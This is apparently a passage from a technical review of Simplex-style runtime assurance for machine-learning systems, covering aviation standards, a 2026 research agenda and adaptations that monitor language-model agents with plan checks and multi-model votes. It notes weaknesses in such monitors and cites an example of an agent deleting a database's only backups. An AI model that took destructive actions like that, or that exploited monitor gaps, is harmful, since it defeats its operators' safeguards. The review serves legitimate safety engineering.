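The standard's architecture is recognisably Simplex. The "complex function" can be any unassured hardware or software, including machine learning. Four other components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets:

- The input manager checks data from unassured sources before the others use it.
- The safety monitor judges whether the complex function or the aircraft is misbehaving.
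- The switch selects whose output the aircraft follows.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The system's coverage is the set of conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. The monitor's threshold for intervening comes from the safety limits, and crossing a limit counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The monitor may return control to the complex function once it behaves acceptably. ASTM lists easier upgrades among the benefits, since developers can change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. Sha and colleagues had much the same purpose in 1995.

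F3269-21 gives guidance on how to build such a system but does not authorize flying one. It states that, at the time of writing, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. It also does not cover the integration of hardware and software, where Bak's work found many of the threats to timing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approached the problem from the design side with "learning assurance", its term for evidence that developers collected suitable data and trained and tested a model properly. This is not a mathematical proof about every input. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites EASA guidance from 2024 and 2026, and classes regulators' documents of this kind as concept papers and roadmaps. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are still developing a joint process standard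 for airborne AI. Grosvenor and colleagues also read the guidance as putting a learned component behind an independently designed monitor and keeping a person able to oversee it. Their company, MSBAI, builds a system on this pattern, so it has an interest in that reading, but the reading is consistent with ASTM's view that engineers may use design-time and runtime assurance together.

### A division of labour proposed in 2026

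In October 2026, 14 researchers, including Taylor Johnson, set out how the methods could share the work. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, assign each a separate task:

- The architecture breaks the system into parts with explicit interfaces, so that a monitor can observe objects, distances and uncertainties instead of a network's internal numbers.
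- Testing finds the conditions in which the system fails, and uses them to set the thresholds at which the safeguard should step in.
- Verification proves properties of the parts that are small and well defined, and turns them into monitors and limits for use during operation.
- A Simplex architecture enforces those limits while the system runs.

Suppose a drone uses a large model to choose a landing site. Engineers might prove that the drone never descends below 10 metres unless the monitor considers the site clear. Tests might then show that the model's judgement becomes unreliable in low light, so the engineers would choose a brightness below which a simple controller makes the drone hover. Zheng and colleagues insist on distinguishing the proven rule from the brightness threshold, because test results are evidence about past behaviour and don't guarantee future behaviour.

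They let the large model propose anything, but give the runtime layer authority over how much of it reaches the motors. They consider proving the behaviour of an unrestricted general-purpose model a worthwhile long-term goal, but do not think engineers should have to wait for it. To make updates less work, they also want engineers to be able to replace a component without verifying the whole system again, provided the new component satisfies the same written contract as the old one. For a neural network, however, showing this may itself require a new proof.

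The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments of its own. It assumes that engineers can build a verified safe controller, which the Vanderbilt cars and the Turtlebot study lacked. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor depends on the perception software's output.

### The pattern without a physical plant

Several 2026 papers adapt the design for software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and cloud services. No differential equation predicts what a tool call will do, so written specifications of the tools and policies replace the plant model. *Soteria* (2026) checks a complete plan against such specifications before the agent calls any tool, and a plan that passes serves as the counterpart of the recoverable region. If no plan passes in full, the agent proceeds with the strongest partly verified one,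 whereas Black-Box Simplex would keep to a plan it had already proved safe. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, replace the decision module's calculation with a vote by several different language models on each proposed change to a cloud system. In their tests, this cut approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5 per cent with a single model to 0.3 per cent, but they do not claim to prove safety. The models' diversity matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and some of the agents in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) use a single model to plan, act and check. Grosvenor and colleagues stay closer to the original design by giving the trusted role to validated physics software, but a simulation can only reject a bad action and cannot recover from one. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies the same separation to testing language models' advice to industry, states that it does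 not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. The verified fallback is the hardest part to replace. A car can brake to a standstill, but stopping an agent after it has deleted a database's only usable backups, as in one of He and Yu's examples, does not restore them.
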